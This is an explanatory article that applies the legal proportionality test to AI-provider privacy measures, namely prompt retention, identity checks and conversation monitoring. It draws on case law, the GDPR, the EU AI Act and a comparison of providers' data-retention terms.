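# Testing whether AI safety measures that intrude on privacy are justified: prompt logging, identity checks and conversation monitoring

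## The measures and the legal test

Companies that run large AI models, and the governments that oversee them, want to stop people from using the models for serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or building weapons. Some of their methods intrude on the privacy of users who have done nothing wrong. Companies store what people type, check who their customers are and search conversations for signs of danger.

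Courts in most constitutional democracies judge state intrusions on individual freedom with a fixed series of questions called the *proportionality test*. Judges ask whether the measure has a basis in law, whether its aim is serious enough, whether it works, whether something milder would do, and whether the gain is worth the intrusion. These questions are also useful to anyone who has to design, approve or challenge an AI safety measure that intrudes on privacy.

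### Three kinds of measure

*Prompt retention* means keeping users' prompts and the model's answers for a set time after the model has handled the request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a retention rule on June 9, 2026 for "Mythos-class" models and future models of similar capability. The rule requires the company to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations, so the rule affected only organizations, for which it ruled out *zero data retention* (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing. Many objected, and by September Anthropic was backing away from the requirement for enterprise customers, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 After Enterprise* (Willing, 2026).

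A *know-your-customer (KYC) check*, a practice taken from banking, requires a company to establish who its customers are and to look more closely at risky ones. It can apply to access to a model or to the rented computing power on which someone could train or run one. Anthropic's list of the models under its retention rule includes one with a similar but simpler check. Anyone can buy access to Claude Fable 5, but only approved partners can use Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic has to know who a partner is to approve it.

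*Conversation monitoring* means checking user conversations for signs of misuse or danger, using software, human reviewers or both. The software is often a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, here harmful or harmless. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early business customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. The data stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that the customer controls. If the system works as OpenAI describes, a company can monitor conversations without being able to read them.

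Safety proposals include prompt logging and conversation monitoring because refusing dangerous requests one at a time misses misuse that shows up only across many requests. A person who means to break into a hospital's network might ask for an explanation of a login protocol on Monday, a script for testing passwords on Tuesday and help with reading an error message on Wednesday. A student or a system administrator could send any of these, so a filter that handles each request separately would not catch them. To see the pattern, someone has to keep the requests or at least connect them. The proposals include identity checks because a ban applies to an account. A banned user who can open a new account under another name is delayed by only a few minutes, and a user with several accounts can also spread one project over all of them.

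### What each step requires

The test applies only if there is an *interference*, which is any act that limits a right, whether or not the act is justified. Storing a person's messages is one example. The steps then follow in order, and a measure that fails any step fails the whole test.

*Legality* requires the measure to rest on a clear, public rule whose use people can foresee. Canadian law is unusually explicit about what qualifies, and Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* collects the case law. A statute or regulation qualifies. A government policy also qualifies if the body that issued it had the authority to do so, it binds generally, and the public can find it and adjust their conduct to it. Internal guidelines for officials do not count. A measure therefore fails if it rests on an unpublished instruction or on wording too vague to supply a standard, although Canadian judges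 rarely find a text that vague.

A *legitimate aim* is a purpose serious enough to justify limiting a right. Canadian judges look for the real purpose the government had when it adopted the measure, stated precisely. The government cannot substitute a better purpose after someone sues, or present the means as the aim (for example, "the purpose of storing messages is to have them on file"). Saving money or administrative trouble has not usually been enough.

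*Suitability*, which Canadian and British judges call rational connection, requires that the measure help to achieve its aim. The government has to show a causal link, by scientific evidence where possible and otherwise by reason and logic, but it need only be reasonable to suppose that the measure may further the aim. A measure can pass even if it helps only a little, but it fails if it is arbitrary or rests on an irrational assumption.

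*Necessity* requires that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim as well. How strictly courts read "as well" matters a great deal. The American judge Harry Blackmun, quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), observed that a judge would have to be unimaginative not to think of something a little less drastic in almost any case, so the strictest reading would defeat almost every measure. Canadian courts therefore do not require a government to choose a less effective option, but they also do not let it dismiss an alternative merely because the results would differ slightly. They ask whether the alternative would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". Measures typically fail this test because they cover everyone when a narrower rule would have achieved the aim.

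The word "necessary" is ambiguous because European human rights law also uses it to describe the seriousness of the problem, a "pressing social need". Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, drew on interviews and focus groups with 14 British officials, police staff and lawyers, and noticed that participants used "necessity" in both senses. An official who reports that necessity has been shown may have shown only that the threat is serious, without looking for a milder measure.

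*Balancing*, or proportionality in the strict sense, compares the gain from the measure with the harm to the right. It is the only step at which the severity of the harm counts in full, because the earlier steps all take the aim as their starting point. Only the measure's own contribution counts as gain, so the horror of mass murder does not count in favour of a rule aimed at mass murder that would hardly ever prevent one. A measure fails at this step if its benefit is too small to justify what it does to people, even if it works and nothing milder could replace it. Such failures are rare in Canada. As of December 2024, the Department of Justice counted only one Supreme Court case, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), in which a law passed every other step but failed this one. The case concerned the retroactive use of a ban on contact with children against convicted sex offenders.

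### A camera in the market square

Suppose a town council puts up cameras in its market square after a run of assaults, and a resident objects. The cameras interfere with privacy because they record everyone who crosses the square, but the interference may be slight, since people on a busy street mostly expect cameras.

If the council acted on an internal memo, the scheme fails the legality test, however many assaults the cameras prevent. The council can fix this by publishing rules on where the cameras stand, who may watch the recordings and when staff must erase them. The aim of preventing assaults is plainly serious, though it would look worse if the minutes showed that the council wanted to save on patrols and mentioned the assaults only after the resident complained. The scheme still fails the suitability test if most of the assaults happened in a passage beside the square, out of view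 of every camera. If the council then moves a camera to cover the passage and the police identify two attackers, the scheme passes that test, even if other attackers get away.

Next, the resident points out that the passage is dark and that lamps would not record anyone. If lamps would prevent as many assaults, the camera fails the necessity test. Suppose the council has already tried lamps and the assaults continued. It still has to explain why the camera records all week when the assaults happen on Friday nights. It has no good answer, so it limits recording to Fridays.

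The scheme is therefore lawful and fairly effective, and has no milder substitute. But the camera can cover the passage only from a position that also takes in the door of a synagogue, and the recordings now show who attends on Friday evenings. Worshippers do not expect surveillance there; one of the lawyers whom Janjeva and colleagues interviewed used the same contrast between a high street and a place of worship. The first four steps do not settle whether preventing a few assaults a year justifies a record of who goes to pray. A judge has to weigh that, and two careful judges might disagree.

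The courts applied the same steps when a Mr Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in public places. The cameras may have scanned his face on two occasions, and at the balancing step he argued that the court should also count the effect on everyone else in the crowd. The Court of Appeal refused in 2020. It held that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier because others were also affected, and that balancing is "not a question of simple multiplication". Critics reply that such a system puts a whole population under surveillance, and that considering each passer-by separately overlooks this harm. This objection seems strong for any measure that slightly affects millions of users. The police still lost the case, largely at the legality step, because their rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

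### From Prussian police law to Bank Mellat

Necessity was the first part of the test that courts enforced. The Prussian General Law of 1794, drafted by the jurist Carl Gottlieb Svarez, made it the duty of the police to take "the necessary measures" for public peace, security and order, but no court could enforce that limit for most of a century. Prussia's Higher Administrative Court opened in 1875, and by the 1880s it was annulling police orders that went beyond what was necessary (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008, *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*). In 1886 it ruled that the police could not make a landowner take down a post at the edge of his property to prevent accidents, because having him light it after dark was enough. The same year it stopped them from closing a shop whose owner sold brandy without a licence, because only the brandy sales were unlawful.

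A test of necessity alone can permit serious harm. In 1929 a court in Jena ruled that a hunter was allowed to shoot and wound a fleeing trespasser because he had no milder way to stop him. The judges declined to weigh the interests on either side. In a 1953 dissertation, Rupprecht Krauss objected that if necessity is the only limit, a negligible public interest can justify a severe infringement. He called the missing step, balancing the two against each other, "proportionality in the narrow sense". Germany's Federal Constitutional Court adopted it in a 1958 case about a Bavarian pharmacy law, where it first treated necessity and balancing as separate requirements. According to Stone Sweet and Mathews, almost every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted the test by the end of the 1990s, with the partial exception of the United States, whose courts use levels of scrutiny instead.

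Canada's version comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). The law at issue presumed that anyone who possessed a narcotic meant to sell it, and left the accused to prove otherwise. The court accepted that curbing the drug trade was important enough to limit the right to be presumed innocent. It struck the presumption down at rational connection, since it is irrational to infer from a small amount of a drug that its owner is a dealer. (Later decisions moved this kind of objection to a later step, which suggests that the boundaries between the steps are less firm than the numbering makes them look.)

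European lawyers work from two treaty texts. Article 8(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights permits interference with private life and correspondence only if it is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for a listed purpose, such as national security, public safety, the prevention of crime or the protection of the rights of others. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies to all Charter rights, requires any limit on a right to have a basis in law, be necessary, and genuinely serve an aim of general interest or the rights of others. The limit must also respect the "essence" of the right, which no gain can justify violating. The German constitution has a similar rule.

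Britain's standard wording of the test dates from the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The case concerned a 2009 Treasury order that restricted an Iranian bank's access to Britain's financial markets because of the bank's alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. Lord Reed reduced the test to four questions: whether the objective is important enough to limit a right; whether the measure is rationally connected to the objective; whether a less intrusive measure could have been used "without unacceptably compromising" the objective; and whether the harm to the people affected outweighs the importance of the objective, to the extent that the measure will contribute to it. The whole court approved this wording but disagreed on the result. The majority struck down the order because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank for a risk that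 other Iranian banks also posed. Lord Reed dissented.

### Who has to prove it, and how far courts defer

Under the older English standard, named after the *Wednesbury* case of 1948, a claimant had to show that officials had acted irrationally. Proportionality shifts the burden to whoever defends the measure. In Canada, the claimant must first prove that a right has been limited, and the party defending the limit, usually the government, must then justify it. Likewise, an applicant to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg must show that the complaint falls within Article 8 before the state has to justify anything. In *Oakes*, the Supreme Court of Canada referred to "a very high degree of probability", but the Department of Justice Canada describes the standard as the ordinary civil one, more likely than not, and adds that courts generally expect cogent and persuasive evidence.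 The department advises officials to start gathering that evidence while drafting the policy, to keep monitoring the policy's effects afterwards, and to keep the material in a form they can publish.

Courts also differ in how readily they accept a government's own judgment. The Strasbourg court allows states a "margin of appreciation", discretion within which it will not overrule them. Lord Reed described its reasoning as "relatively broad-brush" and warned British judges against simply copying it. EU courts vary their strictness with the subject. UK Human Rights Blog notes that in public health cases, such as those on cigarette restrictions, even rather unconvincing evidence may be enough. Judges' own politics may therefore affect the outcome. Janjeva and colleagues cite an experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) in which legal experts' policy preferences appeared to affect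 whether they found an action proportionate.

It is hard to predict how much deference Canadian courts would give an AI safety measure. Judges defer more where the scientific evidence conflicts and people can reasonably disagree about what will work. Both conditions fit most attempts to prevent AI misuse. Judges defer less in criminal matters, where the state is the individual's sole opponent, and they seldom accept a justification for an unreasonable search. A law that made companies store everyone's prompts so that the police could search them later would give a court reasons for both more deference and less.

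## Which rules bind companies and which bind governments

The cases described so far concern measures taken by police forces, a treasury and a town council. Constitutional rights mainly bind states, but most AI safety measures that intrude on privacy are company policy. A user who objects to Anthropic's retention rule cannot ask a constitutional court to apply the proportionality test to the company. The company may have to answer similar questions under other laws. Which laws apply depends on where the user lives and who decided that the company should keep the prompts.

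### Four ways to the same archive

If a company stores every conversation with its chatbot for 30 days on its own initiative, for example to catch people who spread an attack over many requests, ordinary legislation sets the limits. In the European Union, this is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the United States, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to their users' communications, but it has wide exceptions. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business, protection of the provider's own rights and property, and emergencies.

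European human rights law also applies indirectly to such a company, because states must protect people's private lives from other private parties. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer read an engineer's messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found against Romania because Romanian courts had not properly examined whether the employer had warned him of the monitoring, what reasons it had for monitoring him, and whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough.

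An official might ask for the archive informally, perhaps by telephoning the company's head of safety and remarking that other firms have been more helpful. American courts can treat a private search as the government's own if the government encouraged it or took part in it enough, but users may never learn of the call. De Mello Barreto recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, regretted giving in to officials who wanted posts removed during the COVID-19 pandemic, and warns that companies without clear legal limits may also hand over more user data than the law requires. A measure based on such a call would fail the legality step because nobody outside the conversation could know the rule.

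If a statute requires the company to keep the conversations, the state is responsible for the interference with privacy, even though the company stores them. Courts then apply the full proportionality test to the statute, as the EU's Court of Justice has done with laws that made telephone companies keep call records.

The police may also demand conversations that the company already holds. That demand is a separate interference and needs its own justification, no matter who decided to store the conversations. A company can therefore start an archive for its own reasons, and a few years later investigators may be using it more often than anyone else.

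### The questions the GDPR asks a company

The GDPR forbids a company to process personal data without a legal basis, such as the company's "legitimate interests". OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) relies on that basis to prevent misuse of ChatGPT, including by monitoring what users submit, when no specific legal duty applies.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained this basis in *Guidelines 1/2024*, a consultation draft. A company must meet three conditions: it or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, the company must need to process the data for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not take precedence. The EDPB adds that companies should not treat this basis as a "last resort" or choose it automatically.

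These conditions closely resemble legitimate aim, necessity and balancing. According to 2B Advice's *EDPB publishes guidelines on legitimate interest* (2024), the interest must be real, current and precisely stated. "Safety" alone would probably be too vague, but "detecting attempts to break into computer networks" might be precise enough. The necessity condition is met only if no equally effective but less intrusive alternative exists. According to EU Law Analysis (2024), the guidelines are stringent, especially when read with a Court of Justice judgment about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors. The court pointed out that the association could have asked the members first. Suitability is not a separate condition, but data that do not help a company pursue its interest can hardly be necessary.

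Another rule, *data minimisation*, limits a company to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. It applies to each item of data as well as to the scheme as a whole. A company that has shown it needs to keep conversations for 30 days still has to explain why it keeps the holiday photographs users attached to them, and why it needs the user's name on each record when an account number would connect the requests just as well.

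The company carries out this assessment itself before it starts, and a regulator may review it years later or never. When regulators do review it, companies seem to fail at balancing. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported in 2026 on an EDPB review of such cases, in which most companies failed that condition. Canadian laws, by contrast, hardly ever fail at that step alone. The two sets of cases are not strictly comparable, but the difference is not surprising, because a parliament usually has a weightier interest than a firm that wants to sell advertising.

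A firm that wants to prevent a massacre also has a weightier interest. But according to National Law Review, the EDPB cautions that security measures may involve extensive analysis of what people write, which affects the balance. The EDPB also expects a company to weigh the interests again before it gives data to the authorities. Users have a right to object to processing on this basis, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

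OpenAI's policy does not cover what business customers send through its API, because their agreements with OpenAI govern that content. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, the hospital has to justify the processing to its patients. A provider that insists on keeping those notes for its own safety purposes becomes responsible for that retention, which is one reason retention rules for organisations are legally awkward in Europe.

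The European Commission has proposed a special legitimate-interests basis for AI processing. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text of May 21, 2026 deleted it. The proposal was then still before the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, and the ordinary conditions continued to apply.

### What the AI Act orders companies to log

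The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in certain regulated products. They do not require companies to keep every prompt.

Article 12 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people recognise when a system has become dangerous or changed substantially, and monitor how it works in use. The article requires logging input data only for remote biometric identification (such as recognising faces in a crowd), and then only the inputs that led to a match. This suggests that the legislators did not intend to require logs of everything a user types.

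Two further articles set out who must keep the logs. The system's provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The organisation that uses the system has the same duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both duties apply unless data protection law provides otherwise, so neither article exempts a company from the GDPR.

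Suppose a bank buys a tool that uses a general-purpose language model to rank job applications. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied such a system with a partner bank in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They explain that the firm that builds the model into the tool is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. The tool's log might show that it ran at 2:05 on Tuesday, ranked 212 applications and failed to read three. If an applicant asks a chatbot at home to improve a covering letter, these articles do not require anyone to log that conversation, because the applicant is not using a recruitment system.

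None of these duties applies yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the act lists by field, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union set these dates in a regulation it adopted on July 8, 2026. The regulation took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

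### Searches and scrutiny in the United States

American courts use levels of scrutiny instead of a general proportionality test. They choose the level according to the right at stake and the kind of law, and that choice often decides the case. Under *strict scrutiny*, the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. *Intermediate scrutiny* requires an important interest and a law substantially related to it. The Supreme Court applied this level to age checks on pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). *Rational-basis review* requires little more than a sensible reason for the law.

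The Fourth Amendment limits police access to personal records by forbidding "unreasonable searches". A court first asks whether the police conducted a search, which usually means whether they intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. If they did, they generally need a warrant from a neutral magistrate, who must find probable cause and define what they may look for. If there was no search, the amendment requires nothing of the police, so the court doesn't consider how useful the records were or whether the police could have got what they wanted by less intrusive means.

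For decades, courts mostly held that the government did not conduct a Fourth Amendment search when it obtained records from a company. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people who voluntarily give information to a company accept the risk that it will reach the government. The Supreme Court applied this to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Read literally, the doctrine would also cover every prompt typed into a chatbot.

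In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained at least seven days of records showing which mobile phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court declined to extend the doctrine to these records because they reveal far more about a person's life than cheques or dialled numbers do, and because people do not really "share" them when modern life is hardly possible without a phone.

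The US Supreme Court extended this in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant that made Google supply location data for every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data were too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the tracking on.

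The Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected any minimum duration because even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She also gave little weight to the fact that users had opted in. Google had repeatedly urged users to switch the feature on, and warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but had not told them how often it would record them. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice. The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

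The ruling matters for prompts because the Court compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. A conversation with a chatbot looks much more like a document than a dialled number. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, treated the location record as an electronic diary, and therefore as one of the "papers and effects" the amendment names. His approach seems to suit a chat history at least as well.

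De Mello Barreto, who wrote before *Chatrie*, thought that prompts would probably meet *Carpenter*'s concerns about how revealing and extensive the data are. He thought the case for protection was weakest on the third factor he drew from *Carpenter*, whether collection is "inescapable and automatic", because people type their questions deliberately. *Chatrie* makes that weakness less serious. However, as Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Search queries are the closest thing to prompts that a court has considered in these cases. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information,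 including search terms. Prompts will probably receive protection, but police and companies do not yet have a ruling to rely on.

The case also shows how a company's archive attracts official requests. More than 500 million people had switched on Google's location record, a timeline of their travels. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, almost a year before the Court ruled, Google moved the data to users' own devices, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer such warrants.

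### Duties to keep records and duties to report

To help detect crime, Congress has sometimes required companies to keep records and sometimes required them to report what they find. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 did both, requiring banks to record customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above set amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto identifies three features that helped it survive: the government needed legal process to obtain the records, the duties covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear link to law enforcement.

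A law requiring AI companies to keep every prompt would share at most the first of these features. It would cover a teenager's questions about sex and a widow's letters to her dead husband as well as the few requests that matter for safety. *Shultz* was also decided before *Carpenter*, when the Court treated records held by companies as barely private. It therefore supports a duty to record who rents large amounts of computing power better than it supports a duty to store conversations.

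American law requires online services to report images of child sexual abuse that they detect, but does not require them to search for them. Defendants have argued that this duty makes the companies agents of the police. Federal appeals courts have disagreed, relying on the *private-search doctrine*, under which the Fourth Amendment limits only searches by the government. In *United States v. Rosenow*, one of these courts wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because the companies remained free not to search.

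The drawback of that freedom is that a company that must report whatever it finds can avoid reporting by not looking. De Mello Barreto gives the example of Meta, which reports abuse images found on public Facebook feeds but cannot detect them on WhatsApp, where encryption is the default. AI companies could similarly avoid finding anything by moving their models onto users' devices. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to report AI safety incidents within 72 hours but not to monitor anyone, so it would have left the same loophole.

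De Mello Barreto therefore suggests that lawmakers consider a limited duty to keep records, with safeguards beyond those of the Bank Secrecy Act:

- Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.
- Companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and would have to delete the data after a set time unless a warrant preserved them.
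- Police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they came across evidence of other crimes.
- Independent boards would check that the monitoring did not spread to new purposes, and users could sue over improper access.

He presents these as possibilities, some of which may prove unnecessary. They would make a law considerably easier to defend at the necessity and balancing steps, where the narrow purpose and the deletion rule matter most. But if the law orders companies to scan, they are no longer free to refuse, and the argument that won in *Rosenow* would no longer apply. The government would have to defend the scanning as its own search, or persuade a court that automated scanning for a few fixed signs does not count as a search.

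Relying on predefined signs would also miss some of what prompt retention is meant to catch. In the earlier example of the hospital intruder, neither the login protocol nor the error message would set off an alarm by itself. Software could connect them only if the company kept ordinary requests for a while, and the proposal does not specify how long.

### Did the users agree to it?

Defenders of company measures can reply that nobody has to use the product. Users accept the terms when they sign up, and anyone who dislikes being monitored can choose another provider or run an open model themselves. Leaving a state is harder, which is a good reason to hold states to a stricter standard.

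This reply is partly right. Enterprise customers objected to Anthropic's retention rule, and within about three months the company was backing away from it, which is faster than most courts would have acted. But those customers were organisations that could withdraw their contracts. A single subscriber has no such leverage, and an employee uses whatever model the employer has bought. Some people whose information is entered into a model never agreed to anything, such as a patient whose symptoms a doctor describes or a colleague whose emails someone pastes in for a summary.

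Consent is also a poor basis for a safety measure. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw it at any time, and someone planning an attack would be among the first to do so. OpenAI therefore bases its misuse monitoring in Europe on legal duties and legitimate interests, so the questions of necessity and balancing still apply. In the United States, privacy policies often serve as evidence of consent, though de Mello Barreto notes that lawyers frequently question whether that is enough. *Chatrie* gives them another reason to doubt it, at least when the police want the data, because the majority refused to treat a poorly informed tap on a screen as a decision to share.

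A company cannot rely fully on both users' freedom to leave and the effectiveness of its monitoring to justify a measure. If ordinary users can easily switch to a provider that keeps no data, so can the people the measure is supposed to stop. Such *displacement*, the movement of blocked users to another provider or to models they run themselves, reduces the measure's benefit. If switching is hard, the measure may work better, but users' consent means less.

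The consent argument succeeds on one narrow point, that a company acting alone owes its users no justification under the US Constitution. Elsewhere, a real choice makes an intrusion less severe, and a judge or regulator can take that into account, but the other questions still matter.

### Vague terms and the legality step

Most people can learn what a company does with their conversations only from its published terms. A novelist who asks ChatGPT how a character might poison a reservoir can foresee from OpenAI's European policy that the company may monitor what she writes. Under the same policy, if she deletes the conversation, OpenAI will remove it within 30 days unless it needs to keep it longer, for instance for safety or legal reasons. If OpenAI bans her account, it may keep the material to protect its services, and the policy sets no time limit.

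She can foresee much less about who else might read it. OpenAI may share personal data with "government authorities, industry peers, or other third parties" if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms, its policies or the law. She can't tell from this passage how serious the breach must be, who decides, or whether she will be told. A statute that gave the police the same discretion would very probably fail the legality step. South Wales Police lost the facial recognition case largely because they had this kind of discretion.

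OpenAI is not a police force, and in the same passage it promises to share data "in compliance with the law". In Europe that law includes the GDPR, so the company has less freedom than the phrase "sole discretion" suggests. But the legality step depends on what people can work out from the rule in advance, and a novelist should not need a data protection lawyer to learn that the company's discretion is limited.

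A company has a fair reason to leave the signals its classifiers look for out of its terms, since disclosing them could help people evade detection. But that risk doesn't justify hiding how long the company keeps flagged conversations, which kinds of danger lead it to contact the police, or whether a person reviews the case first. Someone planning an attack gains little from knowing that a reviewer will read a flagged conversation before the police do.

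Vague terms also cause problems for lawmakers when a statute relies on them. If parliament required AI companies to report "serious violations of their own usage policies", each company would in effect write part of the law and could change it by updating its policies. Parliament would have to name the dangers itself for the duty to pass the legality step.

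## Describing the measure and how deeply it intrudes

The remaining steps of the test require a description of the measure. No one can look for a milder version without knowing how long the company keeps prompts now, or weigh the harm without knowing who reads them. Published terms often omit one of these facts, so a regulator should get both in writing before arguing about anything else.

### The facts to establish

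A description is complete enough to test when it answers seven questions:

- What does the company collect? It may be content (prompts, answers, uploaded files), identity (a name, a bank card, a passport) or usage data, such as times of use and internet addresses.
- From whom does it collect this? A general measure covers everyone. A targeted one covers only the people, products or events that a stated criterion picks out.
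- For how long does the company keep the data, and what happens when a user presses "delete"?
- Who or what reads them: software, employees, contractors?
- What follows from a flag? It could be a second look, a closed account or a call to the police.
- Who else can obtain the data?
- Can people avoid the measure, and what would it cost them?

Content is usually the most sensitive kind of data. Janjeva and colleagues interviewed a government lawyer who compared the electoral register with a set of private medical records. The medical records are more intrusive from the outset, whatever analysis follows. A chat history can hold much the same material. But usage data can be revealing too. If someone opens a chatbot from a hospice's network at three every morning for a month, the company can guess a good deal about them without reading the chats.

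Assessors easily overlook who else can obtain the data, because the company's plans don't cover it. Part 2 of Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) describes four ways conversations can leave the user's control. The company may refer them to the police, the state may demand them, an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain them, or a thief may steal them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants AI companies to insist on warrants, resist unlawful bulk requests and publish how many government requests they receive.

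Janjeva and colleagues wrote a longer set of questions for British intelligence agencies and police, under six headings: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. They focused on analysing data an agency already holds, so they did not ask whether people could have avoided the collection. Their questions are most useful for finding out what happens inside a monitoring system. They ask whether a person looks at the material after one automated filter or several, whether a flag sets off further collection or feeds another automated system before anyone has checked it, and whether there is a limit to how much the staff can review. They also ask whether the intrusion stays constant, adds up or multiplies as a system covers more people, a point their interviewees seldom raised.

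None of this produces a score. Some interviewees feared that numbers would give "false confidence", especially in middling cases where the details matter most. A completed form doesn't excuse a breach. In 2023 Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal criticised the practice of recording unlawful data-handling failures as "high legal risk", as if they were only risks to monitor. The people who want a measure should not be the only ones to describe it. Janjeva and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholars de Londras and Tregidga that advance assessments may reinforce a policy's assumptions when they should challenge them.

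### What the companies ordinarily keep

The table gives providers' ordinary terms as of 2026, which are the measure that applies to most people. It leaves out the special rules that some providers apply to their most capable models. OpenAI's terms come from *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, *Data governance and compliance* (2025) and the company's developer documentation. Anthropic's come from *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's come from the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the company's documents on Workspace, Google Cloud and abuse monitoring. An API is the connection through which a developer's own software uses a model.

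| Product | How long the provider ordinarily keeps chats or requests | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT for consumers | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | Until the user deletes them | Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more |
| OpenAI: API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Zero data retention for approved customers; longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
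| Anthropic: Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic: Claude for Work | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic: API | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention by agreement; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Google: Gemini app for consumers | 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit; 72 hours if the user turns "Keep Activity" off | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |
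| Google: Gemini app in Workspace | 18 months unless the administrator chooses 3 or 36 | 72 hours if history is off |
| Google: Google Cloud, abuse monitoring | Up to 90 days, and only after software detects suspicious activity | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default |
| Google: Gemini API, abuse monitoring | 55 days | |

Some of these terms have odd effects. Google disconnects chats from a user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which protects the user's identity. But because the reviewed chats are no longer linked to her, they remain when she deletes her history. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years but its classifiers' scores for up to seven, so a user who disputes a score in the fourth year might find that the company still has the score but has deleted the conversation she needs to challenge it.

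"Zero" retention has exceptions too. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected ones for a person to review, even if the customer has zero data retention. On Google Cloud, according to *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, customers have to turn off or avoid several features to get zero retention. For instance, if they let the model draw on Google Maps, Google stores their prompts for 30 days, and they can't turn that storage off.

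An organisation with a lawyer and an account manager can negotiate or configure much of this, while a consumer chooses among a few settings, often without enough information to choose well. Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025) reports that six leading American companies feed what users type back into their models, and that AI developers' privacy documents are often unclear. In an earlier part of his study, Christakis (2026) compared five providers and accepted that their promises not to sell user data were genuine, but found that they disclosed too little about the contractors and suppliers they share it with. As a result, users typically can't tell who may have access to their conversations.

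### Whether software intrudes less than a person

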